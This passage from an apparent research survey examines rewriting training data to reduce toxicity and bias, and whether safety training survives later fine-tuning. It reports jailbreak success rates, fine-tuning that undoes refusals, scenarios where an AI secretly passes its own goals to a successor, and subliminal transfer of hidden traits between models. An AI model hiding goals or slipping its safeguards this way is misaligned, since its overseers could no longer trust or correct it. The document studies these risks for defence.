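Similar errors got into the quiz that Jiang and colleagues used to check whether facts had survived rewriting. In one post, the writer speculates that mining companies would move to Africa to escape a tax. The expected answer to the quiz question about where multinational mining companies operate is "Africa".

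A single prompt produced both the quiz and the rewritten posts. The fine-tuned model's score of 92% therefore measures how well the rewrites preserved the statements that Gemini listed as facts. The quiz doesn't cover facts that Gemini missed, and the model scores points for learning any that Gemini got wrong.

### Variety in the corpus and in the model

The models that Shao and colleagues fine-tuned on rewritten hate speech became much less toxic, but also less varied and less fluent. The researchers measured variety by dividing the number of distinct trigrams (sequences of three words or tokens) in a model's continuations by the length of the text, and fluency by the continuations' perplexity under LLaMA2-7B. They also gave each model MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. The table compares each model before and after training on rewrites from their full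 method, HSPD.

| Model | Distinct trigrams | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.46 → 0.22 | 17.5 → 21.5 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.44 → 0.21 | 7.5 → 18.4 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.45 → 0.26 | 16.7 → 22.9 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.46 → 0.21 | 10.7 → 25.0 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

Shao and colleagues describe the effect on the exam as negligible, which seems to understate it. LLaMA2-7B's lead over guessing fell by about a seventh, from 15.9 points to 13.6, and Falcon-7B's fell by more than a quarter.

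The fine-tuned GPT2-XL also wrote shorter continuations, some of them empty. An empty continuation can't be toxic, so part of the drop in toxicity may come from the model writing less.

It is unclear how much of this damage comes from rewriting. The comparison is with untouched models, not with models fine-tuned on the original posts, and any training on 640 short texts could narrow a model's output. UniDetox, the rival method that rewrites nothing, also reduced distinct trigrams in LLaMA2-7B, from 0.44 to 0.27, but slightly improved perplexity, from 7.5 to 7.0. So the loss of variety may come largely from fine-tuning on a small dataset, while the loss of fluency seems to depend more on the training text. Even the loss of fluency could come from the hate speech itself rather than the rewriting, since informal, angry posts are already hard to predict.

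For GPT2-XL, the final selection step accounts for much of the loss of diversity and fluency. With three candidate rewrites per post, the model had a distinct-trigram score of 0.32 and a perplexity of 16.5. With the full method's 18 candidates, it was less toxic, but its distinct-trigram score fell to 0.22 and its perplexity rose to 21.5.

A developer who checked only the rewritten corpus would have missed all this. The share of distinct trigrams in the corpus rose from 0.72 to 0.74, and the average text became slightly longer. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that their rewritten 4chan posts were about as varied as the originals. The average distance between numerical representations of the messages' meaning was also higher for the rewrites than for conversations that Gemini had invented (1.1 against 0.99). Starting from real text therefore seems to preserve variety in a corpus.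 But Jiang and colleagues did not measure variety in the output of a model trained on the corpus, where Shao and colleagues found the loss.

Counts of word sequences also miss some changes, because two messages about different subjects share few word pairs even if the rewriter has given both the same polite tone. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and personal style. Their examples of words that disappeared from the corpus include many slurs, but also "waterfall", "brightly" and the spelling "collectin".

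They also counted toxic words in the model's output, using the 50 most characteristic word stems in the original hate speech, and found that GPT2-XL used these stems 40% less often after fine-tuning. But the list includes "black", "gay" and "jews" alongside the insults, so a model could improve its score by no longer mentioning these groups.

### Text by and about minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) documented this kind of loss in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using methods that did not involve rewriting. They applied four detoxification methods to a version of GPT-2. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments, and the other three used a classifier or a second model to steer or select its output. They then tested the model on harmless tweets. Some were in African-American English, and others had the same content in the English more typical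 of white Americans. A further set mentioned minorities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger treatment widened the gap. The model's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English before treatment, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method.

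Crowdworkers compared continuations from the treated models with those from the original GPT-2. They rated the treated models as less toxic but worse at staying on topic, especially when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four treatments rely on. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words for these groups appear disproportionately in comments labelled toxic. A classifier learns both patterns, and the treatment then steers the model away from harmless text.

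Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found the same problem with filtered pretraining data. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on a web corpus after removing documents above a chosen toxicity score. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They measured each model's loss, the average penalty for failing to predict the next token.

Filtering raised the loss on every group's text, but by different amounts. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors almost equally well (losses of 3.412 and 3.414). After filtering, it predicted text about female actors less well than text about male actors. Of the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and its loss rose the most. The loss also rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English.

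Neither study tested a rewritten corpus, but rewriting might preserve topics better than filtering does. If a filter deletes a post about a gay couple, the corpus loses both the post's topic and its wording. A good rewrite can keep the topic but is less likely to keep the dialect, particularly if the rewriter turns the post into a textbook chapter or a conversation for schoolchildren. If the scorer that selects text for rewriting tends to misclassify African-American English as abuse, the rewriter will standardise more of it than of other English.

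Such a loss would barely change an overall average. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that African-American English makes up 0.07% of documents in the web corpus they used. If those documents are of average length and a model's loss on them rises by a full point, the average for the corpus rises by 0.0007. Shao and colleagues and Jiang and colleagues report quality as averages of this kind, so their results can't rule out such a loss.

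### Knowledge of the harm itself

A model trained without examples of abuse may be worse at recognising it. When Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on the internal representations of their most strictly filtered model, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.73, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. The drop is modest, but it could weaken any safety method that relies on the model's own representations of toxicity.

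Li and colleagues found a larger effect on control in their experiment with 4chan posts. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output, from 0 to 100, after different treatments that developers can apply after pretraining.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on sample answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
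| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the activity inside a model away from a direction that represents toxicity. It causes side effects when that direction overlaps with the direction for some other concept. If the two directions are *v* and *w*, each of length one, a shift of size *s* along *v* also moves the model by

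*s*(*v* · *w*)

along *w*. With an overlap of 0.8, a shift of 10 changes the other concept by 8. With an overlap of 0.2, it changes it by 2. Li and colleagues suggest that a model gives a concept a more separate direction if it sees more examples of it. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, they found that the overlap for a rare pattern did fall as they added examples.

Strong steering still made the 4chan model considerably worse at predicting ordinary text, so it is fairer to compare the two models at similar loss. By that comparison, the 4chan model was substantially less toxic. With medium steering, it had a loss of 2.85 and a toxicity of 8.2, while the clean model with strong steering had a loss of 2.88 and a toxicity of 19.8.

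After fine-tuning on sample answers, the 4chan model was only 1.7 points less toxic than the clean one, though it had started 8.1 points more toxic. The evidence on resistance to attack is weak. Li and colleagues attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string optimised to prevent a refusal. With strong steering, 46% of the attacks succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. The difference is 15 requests, which could be chance. Without steering, both models complied at least 80% of the time.

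These results are consistent with the higher attack success rate that Maini and colleagues measured after training on only the safest pages. It is less clear that they count against rewriting, because Li and colleagues compared toxic text with no toxic text, not with rewritten text. A page that explains why a slur is offensive may teach a model something about abuse, but if the page omits the slur and how people use it, the model may not recognise actual abuse. Keeping a small, labelled share of the originals beside the rewrites would avoid some of this loss, and Safety Pretraining already does something similar with its harmfulness tags.

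Dangerous technical detail differs from abusive text such as a 4chan post, which mainly teaches a model what abuse looks like. A recipe for a nerve agent teaches a model how to make one. The model can recognise most requests for such a recipe from the topic alone, so it has much less need of the contents, and a useful rewrite removes them. Chen, Tucker and colleagues found that filtering out text about weapons lowered a model's harmful capabilities without reducing its useful ones. In the artificial medical world, a rewrite that kept the dangerous fact and added a warning did worse than deletion.

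Removing this knowledge can make a model worse at detecting dangerous requests. Someone planning an attack might ask about an ordinary-looking ingredient or a single laboratory step, and a model trained without the recipe could fail to connect the question to it. A developer could train a separate model on that knowledge and use it only to screen requests. This approach is harder to apply to abuse, because the model that writes the answers also has to detect when its own words are insulting.

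## Whether the behaviour returns after further training

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, and a customer may fine-tune it again on company documents or school exercises. Rewriting a pretraining corpus is worth the expense only if the effect lasts through this later training.

Unwanted behaviour can return because the model learns it again from later data. Suppose a developer balances a corpus so that half of the nurses in it are women, then fine-tunes the model on biographies in which 90% of the nurses are women. The best prediction of how often a nurse is a woman moves back towards 90%, and balancing the corpus has made little difference.

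Behaviour can also return because earlier training may only have suppressed it in certain situations, without removing it. Later training on a harmless subject can undo the suppression.

A developer who confuses these causes will fix the wrong thing. Better pretraining data can do little against a biased fine-tuning set, and cleaning a set of arithmetic problems won't restore a model's refusals. The best clue to the cause is usually whether the later data contains material related to the behaviour, since biographies contain gender stereotypes but arithmetic problems contain no requests for malware.

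### Fine-tuning data that teach the bias again

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested how much a pretrained model's bias matters after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks, one of which was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography without pronouns. For each of 28 occupations, they divided the share of women's biographies that the model classified correctly by the share of men's, so a ratio of 1 means no gap.

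In the other task, the model decides whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic. The researchers measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments containing any of 50 terms for groups of people, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

They also measured intrinsic bias before fine-tuning. For occupations, they compared the log-probabilities of "she" and "he" in sentences such as "[blank] is a nurse", correcting for how probable each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. For the 50 terms, they had the model complete sentences about each group and scored how negative its words were.

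They then altered the model before fine-tuning. In some runs they added random noise to its word vectors, and in others they removed a gender direction at up to 50 times the standard strength. In the most drastic version, they skipped pretraining and fine-tuned a network with random weights.

None of this changed the gaps between occupations much. At the strongest setting for removing the gender direction, the gaps had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the untreated model. They also stayed nearly the same size, which a high correlation alone would not show. Male surgeons' biographies were still 1.3 times as likely as female surgeons' to be classified correctly.

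The run without pretraining is the most relevant to rewriting. Its gaps still had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the ordinary model, which gives a rough limit on what rewriting the pretraining corpus could achieve for this task. The limit is rough because accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 80.4%, and a weaker model may rely more on crude cues.

To compare the two sources of bias, the researchers fitted the equation

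log(ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × (intrinsic bias) + β₂ × (share of women) + controls,

where the share of women is the share of an occupation's biographies that use "she" in the fine-tuning data. A 10% rise in this share went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio. A fall of 0.3 in the log-probability gap, about what the treatment achieved for nurses, went with a rise of only 0.5%. For surgeons, whose ratio was about 0.77, these changes would give 0.82 and 0.773.

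Pretraining mattered more for detecting toxic comments. False flags rose 3.7% with a typical increase in the negative sentiment a model associated with a group, and 6.3% with a 10% rise in the toxic share of comments mentioning that group. Adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the median bias, but not the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay".

Steed and colleagues changed weights and fine-tuning data but did not rewrite pretraining text. Tokpo and colleagues also object to how that study measured intrinsic bias. The method that removes a gender direction changes only the model's output, not its inner layers, while the pronoun test depends on associations in those layers. The method may therefore have lowered the test score without removing as much bias as it seemed to.

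The objection is reasonable but has limited force. When Tokpo and colleagues reversed the test and had the model predict occupations from pronouns, the same treatment still scored lowest of those they compared. The run without pretraining doesn't depend on the treatment.

### Bias with two sufficient sources

Steed and colleagues balanced the fine-tuning data by dropping biographies of the more common gender in each occupation. This should have closed the gaps if the share of women in the data predicts them, but the gaps barely changed, and the new ones had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals.

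The proposed explanation is that the share of women is a proxy for other patterns in the text. Dropping some biographies doesn't change how the remaining ones describe men and women. A set with equal numbers of biographies of male and female surgeons can still contain many words associated with gender, and a pretrained model has already learned those associations.

A similar experiment with toxic comments separates the two sources of bias more clearly. The researchers removed every comment that mentioned one of the groups from the fine-tuning data, then compared the resulting model's pattern of false flags with that of a model trained on all the comments.

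| Correlation with the ordinary model | All comments kept | Comments mentioning the groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pretraining | 1 (the comparison itself) | 0.93 |
| Without pretraining | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pretrained model kept almost the same biases even when the fine-tuning comments never mentioned the groups. It classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. The model without pretraining learned a similar pattern from a small number of mentions in the comments. The pattern disappeared only when the model had no pretraining and the comments didn't mention the groups.

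The last figure may exaggerate the effect, because the model without pretraining was a poor classifier (67.4% accuracy against 94.3%) whose errors are partly noise. Still, the table shows why a useful treatment can look useless. If pretraining and fine-tuning can each produce the bias, cleaning one changes little unless the other is cleaned too.

### Swapping in pretraining, fine-tuning or both

Tokpo and colleagues tested this with rewritten text. They took the BERT Large and ALBERT Large models that Webster and colleagues had pretrained with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), and fine-tuned them on biographies and on online comments. In some runs they also applied CDA to the fine-tuning data, swapping names as well as gendered words. The table gives the gap between men and women in the share of cases the model detected correctly.

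| Pretraining text | Fine-tuning text | BERT, biographies | ALBERT, biographies | BERT, comments | ALBERT, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.044 | 0.077 |
| CDA | Original | 0.132 | 0.142 | 0.055 | 0.078 |
| Original | CDA | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| CDA | CDA | 0.116 | 0.115 | 0.026 | 0.042 |

CDA in pretraining alone did not significantly narrow the gap in any of the four columns, and in three the gap was slightly wider. CDA in fine-tuning narrowed it in all four. On biographies, using CDA in both stages gave the smallest gap for each model, but the extra benefit of about 0.006 is smaller than the margins of error (0.01 to 0.03), so this is weak evidence that both stages contribute. On comments, the CDA-pretrained models had no clear advantage.

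The researchers also swapped the gendered words and names in each test biography and measured how much the model's prediction changed. For BERT, CDA in fine-tuning cut the average change from 0.051 to 0.008, but narrowed the gap between men and women by only a tenth. The model had almost stopped using gendered words and names, so most of the remaining gap must come from other differences between the biographies. These are the proxies that De-Arteaga and colleagues found after deleting names and pronouns.

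### Why CDA lasted on a different task

Webster and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with the same CDA models. They tracked the similarity measure while fine-tuning the models to rate how close two sentences are in meaning. At first, they froze the pretrained network and trained only a small component on top of it, and both accuracy and the correlation between ratings and the gender balance of occupations were low. Both rose as they trained the whole network, but the correlation rose much less in the CDA model than in ordinary BERT.

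They describe this as resistance to relearning, but some of the rise in ordinary BERT's measured bias may be existing bias becoming visible. A model that can't yet rate similarity can't show a gender bias in its ratings. As it learns the task, it begins to use associations from pretraining, and the CDA model has fewer of these.

They also tried freezing parts of the network, which limits how much fine-tuning can change. The CDA model kept its low correlation and stayed as accurate as ordinary BERT however many layers they froze. A model pretrained with more dropout lost accuracy when they froze most of its layers, so the extra dropout seems to have removed some useful information too.

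The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. CDA also did not help when Webster and colleagues tested their models on biographies. The results differ mainly by task.

In the biographies, a person's gender helps predict their occupation. Suppose a set has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the nurses and 15% of the surgeons are women. A model that guesses "nurse" for every woman will be right for 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.15), or 86%, of them. Fine-tuning on the biographies therefore rewards the model for using any clue to gender, whatever it learned before.

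The similarity task trains a model to rate how close two sentences are in meaning, and knowing which jobs women usually do helps little with that. Training on this task is therefore less likely to restore the association. The test also uses the words "man" and "woman", which CDA had swapped. Both features make a lasting effect more likely, and Webster and colleagues plotted training curves only for this task.

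### Bias under prompting

Many users never fine-tune a model. They write instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples, and the model's weights stay the same, so no new dataset can overwrite what it learned in pretraining.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) compared the two situations in four models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral families. The task was again coreference, and each sentence identified two people by occupation. The bias for each occupation is the difference between how often the model chooses it for a male pronoun and for a female one. They measured this from the model's next-token probabilities and again after prompting it with a multiple-choice question.

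For every model, the two sets of biases had a correlation of at least 0.94. For the smaller Llama model, the correlation stayed at or above 0.90 with up to 100 worked examples added to the prompt, even when the examples contradicted the stereotypes. In a separate question-answering test of other characteristics, the lowest correlations ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status.

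Such high correlations are expected, because the researchers were testing the same weights on the same sentences in two formats. The correlations also don't show whether average bias fell. In the largest Llama model, it fell from 22% to 10% under a simple prompt, while the pattern across occupations stayed much the same. In the older studies that found little connection, researchers had usually fine-tuned the model and had often measured bias differently before and after fine-tuning.

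Instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, had a similar effect. It lowered Mistral's average bias from 41% to 34% and Falcon's from 31% to 29%, and the biases before and after tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher. Gadhia and colleagues also found that job stereotypes persisted in OLMo 3.

Prompts designed to reduce bias worked inconsistently. One method asks the question with neutral placeholders instead of gendered terms, then asks again with the original terms. It cut average bias in the smaller Llama model from about 27% to 6%, but the correlation with the original biases remained at 0.88 or higher in the other three models. Asking a model to explain and correct its own stereotypes slightly increased the bias.

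Sivakumar and colleagues conclude that developers should make pretrained models fairer, but they claim only a correlation. They did not reduce the bias in a pretrained model and then measure it under prompting. Still, the case for rewriting training data is better for models that are only prompted than for models later fine-tuned on a large, skewed dataset, because a prompt contains far less data that could teach the bias again.

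### Safety training that arithmetic undoes

Safety researchers have mostly studied the opposite situation, in which the later data are unrelated to the behaviour. Maini and colleagues followed a standard model and a safety-pretrained one through three stages. After pretraining, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model 11%. After the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusal, both models complied with almost no harmful requests.

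At that point, an ordinary safety test would not have shown a difference between the standard model and the safety-pretrained one. But after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the standard model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's rose only slightly.

The figures are not fully consistent. A near-quadrupling to 38.8% implies a rate of about 10% before the mathematics training, which is too high to call "near-zero". The first stage also tested the model by having it continue a text, because a base model can do only that, while the later stages used direct requests. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two models after the mathematics training.

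Mathematics problems can't have taught the standard model to help with fraud or violence, so the tendency must already have been there, and the refusals must have been easy to weaken. Sam and colleagues cite evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of an answer, which would also explain why attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer work so well.

The willingness probably comes from the model's general habit of continuing any text and answering any question, not from harmful pages. Refusing is an exception to that habit, and a set of problems in which every question gets an answer strengthens the habit without giving the model any practice in refusing. This explains why the refusal dialogues in pretraining helped and why deleting harmful text did not. In the ablation, training on only the safest pages made a model less safe after the same fine-tuning.

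The effect of the harmfulness tags seems to last longer if a model learns them early. After further training on mathematics, the attack success rate was about 30% for a model that had standard pretraining and saw the tags only in instruction tuning, compared with about 8% for a model that had trained on them since pretraining. But the second model had also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which by themselves reduced the rate to 20%, so the timing of the tags can explain only part of the difference.

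### Knowledge that is really missing

If a model never learned a fact, fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can't expose it. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data from which they had removed documents on the subject. For comparison, they took a model pretrained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text.

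Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. We would expect this difference if filtering keeps knowledge out of a model and circuit breaking only hides it.

The researchers then tried to teach the knowledge back, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers over as many as 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as earlier defences, many of which fail within a few hundred steps. An attacker with enough of the right documents could still train for longer, but *Deep Ignorance* points out that getting those documents may be the main obstacle. The collection used in this attack, together with related datasets and tests, cost over $200,000 to make.

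Filtering did not stop the models from using information in their prompts. When the researchers included a paper's abstract containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but an attack that combined fine-tuning with a supplied passage defeated both.

The study also used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial language model, to rewrite the dangerous papers with false information. One version made subtle changes that a layperson would miss, and the other replaced the dangerous details with school-level facts about cells. The researchers mixed these documents into the last stage of pretraining, expecting false beliefs to make the true ones harder to teach.

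The false documents did not improve on filtering. They slightly slowed relearning as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on other tests, models trained with them often did better at the dangerous subject than models trained without them. The researchers suspect that text full of biological terms helped the models guess, and that thousands of unrelated errors did not produce a coherent false belief. This is further evidence that rewriting dangerous facts can be worse than deleting them, even when the rewrite deliberately falsifies them.

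Filtering did not have the same lasting effect on a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests. *Deep Ignorance* tested two models from the Safety Pretraining project, one standard and one trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. The researchers fine-tuned both on 3,900 examples of harmful requests and answers. The filtered model resisted this fine-tuning only slightly better than the standard model, and it was much easier to attack by putting several examples of harmful answers in the prompt. It isn't clear whether the filtered model was trained on the rephrased pages, so the result is stronger evidence against deletion than against rewriting.

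The proposed explanation is that compliance, unlike a fact, requires no precise knowledge, and training on almost any text can produce it. A stereotype is similar in this respect, so an ordinary fine-tuning set can teach it to the model again.

### When to introduce the safer text

Sam and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on school mathematics. With steered decoding, the safest models were again those trained on rewritten data from the start of pretraining, as with the base models. The paper is inconsistent about the best time to introduce the data under ordinary sampling. According to the abstract, it is after 20% to 60% of pretraining, but according to the description of results after the mathematics fine-tuning, it is at 0% or 20%.

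Introducing the rewritten data 20% of the way through training does well by either account. The model first trains on 120 billion tokens of safe text, then on 480 billion that include the rewritten data. When the researchers attacked the models with strings optimised to prevent refusals, starting at 20% or 60% also gave more protection than starting at 0% or using only safe text. However, models that trained on the rewritten data earlier were less likely to refuse harmless requests.

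In a related experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added new documents instead of rewriting old ones. They tested whether a model learns how to behave from what it reads about AI systems. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models and gave them scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly pass on its own goals. The scenarios came in two sets, and the researchers generated documents about situations like those in the first set but not the second. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the base model chose the harmful action.

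| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the training tokens. Documents about good behaviour helped much more than deletion did, and the second column shows that the models had not just memorised particular situations. The test is still narrow, because choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

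All the models then received the same further training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text.

The subject of the later training data probably matters too. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text, whereas the scenarios tested deception and the pursuit of power. The later training therefore did little to teach or correct the tested behaviour, and the model with the good examples became slightly worse than before. Safety training aimed at that behaviour might have narrowed the difference between the models.

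Tice and colleagues report that adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. If this also held for rewritten web pages, a developer could start from an existing base model and avoid most of the cost. But the evidence from rewritten pages is less encouraging about starting that late. The latest start Sam and colleagues tried was 60% of the way through training, and their two accounts conflict on whether even that was too late.

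## What the rewriting model adds

A model trained on rewritten text also learns from whatever did the rewriting. A word list adds little of its own. It can contain a bad pair, such as governor and matron, and one-sided swapping can overcorrect, but anyone can read the list and work out what it will do to a corpus. A language model, which nobody can inspect this way, chooses nearly every word when it rephrases a page, and its choices reflect its own training.

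### Stereotypes, style and errors

Those choices can include stereotypes. *StereoTales* (2026), a study of open-ended writing in several languages, found harmful stereotypes across models and providers. Like the job stereotypes in OLMo 3, these stereotypes seem to persist through later training. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed bias through more than 780 saved versions of models and found that it emerged very early in pretraining and stayed largely stable afterwards.

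A rewriting model is most likely to introduce a stereotype when it has to invent details. A page of instructions for fraud may mention no people, but a dialogue based on it needs two speakers. If the model usually gave the person asking about fraud a name from one ethnic group, the rewritten corpus would associate that group with fraud even though the original pages did not.

The size of the effect depends on how often the rewriter supplies such details. Suppose it supplies a share *r* of the mentions of an occupation. If the original text has a skew of *s* and the rewriter's own writing a skew of *b*, the new corpus has a skew of

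(1 − *r*)*s* + *rb*.

Thaler and colleagues measured a gap of 25 points in the corpus and 35 in the model's own writing. If both gaps are in the same direction, a rewriter that supplied 5% of the mentions would raise the corpus gap to 25.5 points, and one that supplied 80% would raise it to 33.

The style a rewriting model adds is easier to notice than any stereotypes it adds, as in Safety Pretraining's lessons for schoolchildren. Two rewritten corpora were about as varied as the originals when measured by word counts, but these counts can miss a shared moralising tone and don't measure stereotypes.

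Some evidence suggests that models learn the wording of the model that wrote their training text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared a control student with a student trained on text from a teacher that preferred a particular animal. The teacher and both students chose the same image in 334 cases. After the animals' names were removed, the teacher-trained student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 of these cases and the control student's was closer in 71, with 95 ties.

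A rewriter's mistakes also enter the corpus. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) has a model check its own output for toxicity and rewrite what it flags, then trains the model to prefer the rewrites. In a preliminary test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct missed 9.5% of toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 4.7% of harmless ones. One version of Phi-3-mini missed none but flagged 30.5% of the harmless ones.

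The method reduced toxicity in all four models that Zhang and colleagues trained, but between 8% and 21.5% of each model's outputs were still toxic. The best result came from Llama-3.2-3B, the weakest of the four at detection. Llama-3.1-8B detected toxicity almost perfectly, yet 20% of its outputs were still toxic. A developer therefore can't choose a rewriter by its detection score alone.

Web authors make many different mistakes, which partly cancel out in a large corpus, but a single rewriter may make the same mistake on thousands of pages. If it tends to write that the victims of every lynching were hanged from trees, as in the Duluth example, a model trained on those pages will learn that as a fact.

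### Subliminal learning

A careful reader can see stereotypes, style and errors, but not subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Cloud and colleagues described it in 2025. They told a teacher to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model on the numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Teachers with broadly harmful behaviour also passed that behaviour on through numbers.

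*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction. This changes its answers about animals and slightly changes which numbers it tends to write. A student with the same internal structure can predict those numbers better by making the same shift, which also gives it the teacher's preference for owls. When the researchers removed this direction from a teacher while it was writing, its students acquired almost none of the trait. They found the same mechanism with computer code and paraphrased text.

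### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues tested whether a trait can pass through rewriting that preserves the meaning. They used GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, as both teacher and student. They instructed one teacher to love a certain animal and gave a neutral teacher no such instruction. Both teachers took 1,000 sentences on subjects unrelated to animals, such as how microscopes work, and paraphrased each one many times. They were told to preserve the original intent and output only the paraphrase.

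A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those above 0.95. They also removed refusals, comments on the task and words associated with the animal. For the animals with the strongest effects, a third model rechecked samples of the accepted paraphrases and rejected about 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned one student on 10,000 paraphrases from each teacher and asked it each of 50 questions about its favourite animal 200 times.

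In a harder version, the sentences disparaged the animal. A teacher that favored dolphins paraphrased statements such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the student named the animal than a student trained on neutral paraphrases of the same sentences.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Disparaging sentences |
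|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The disparaging sentences did not block the effect. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the effect, because the student trained on neutral paraphrases of the same sentences did not differ significantly from the original model. The teacher also rarely softened the insults. A manual check of the paraphrases flagged by the third model found softened or reversed statements in 0.3% of the accepted dolphin samples and 0.1% of the eagle samples.

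These paraphrases had passed strict checks, which is worrying for anyone rewriting a corpus. A measure of similarity to the original, like the one HSPD uses to choose among candidates, would rank them highly.

The experiment is narrow. Only two of the five animals showed strong effects, and the researchers used only those two for the disparaging sentences. No person systematically checked whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning, so subtle differences may remain. The teacher and student were the same model, and the only traits tested were animal preferences. These may be unusually easy to change, since a model has little reason to prefer dolphins to eagles. It is not yet known whether paraphrases can pass on a willingness to help with fraud.

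### Transfer between different models

A newly pretrained model starts from random weights, so it is never a copy of its rewriter. This matters because Cloud and colleagues' proof assumes that the teacher and student began with the same weights. Under that assumption, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that transfer occurs between different models but is usually much weaker. They had teachers from two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, write number sequences. They measured transfer as the rise in the probability a student assigns to the teacher's favourite animal, compared with a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

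| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia: different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo: different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

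The medians leave out the runs that failed to beat the controls, so the typical gain between different models was even smaller. Some runs gained more, including one that gained 61 points between Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. But the strongest Pythia results of this kind often came after so much training that the students had become worse at language.

Newer results show that subliminal learning can work across models, contrary to what Blank and colleagues concluded, but a developer can still expect much less transfer from an unrelated rewriter. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar limit for letter counting. The skill passed between copies of a Qwen model through answers to unrelated questions, but a Nemotron model trained on the same kind of answers scored 9.5%, no better than its control at 9.3%. The Nemotron model reached 80.9% when trained on letter counting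 directly.

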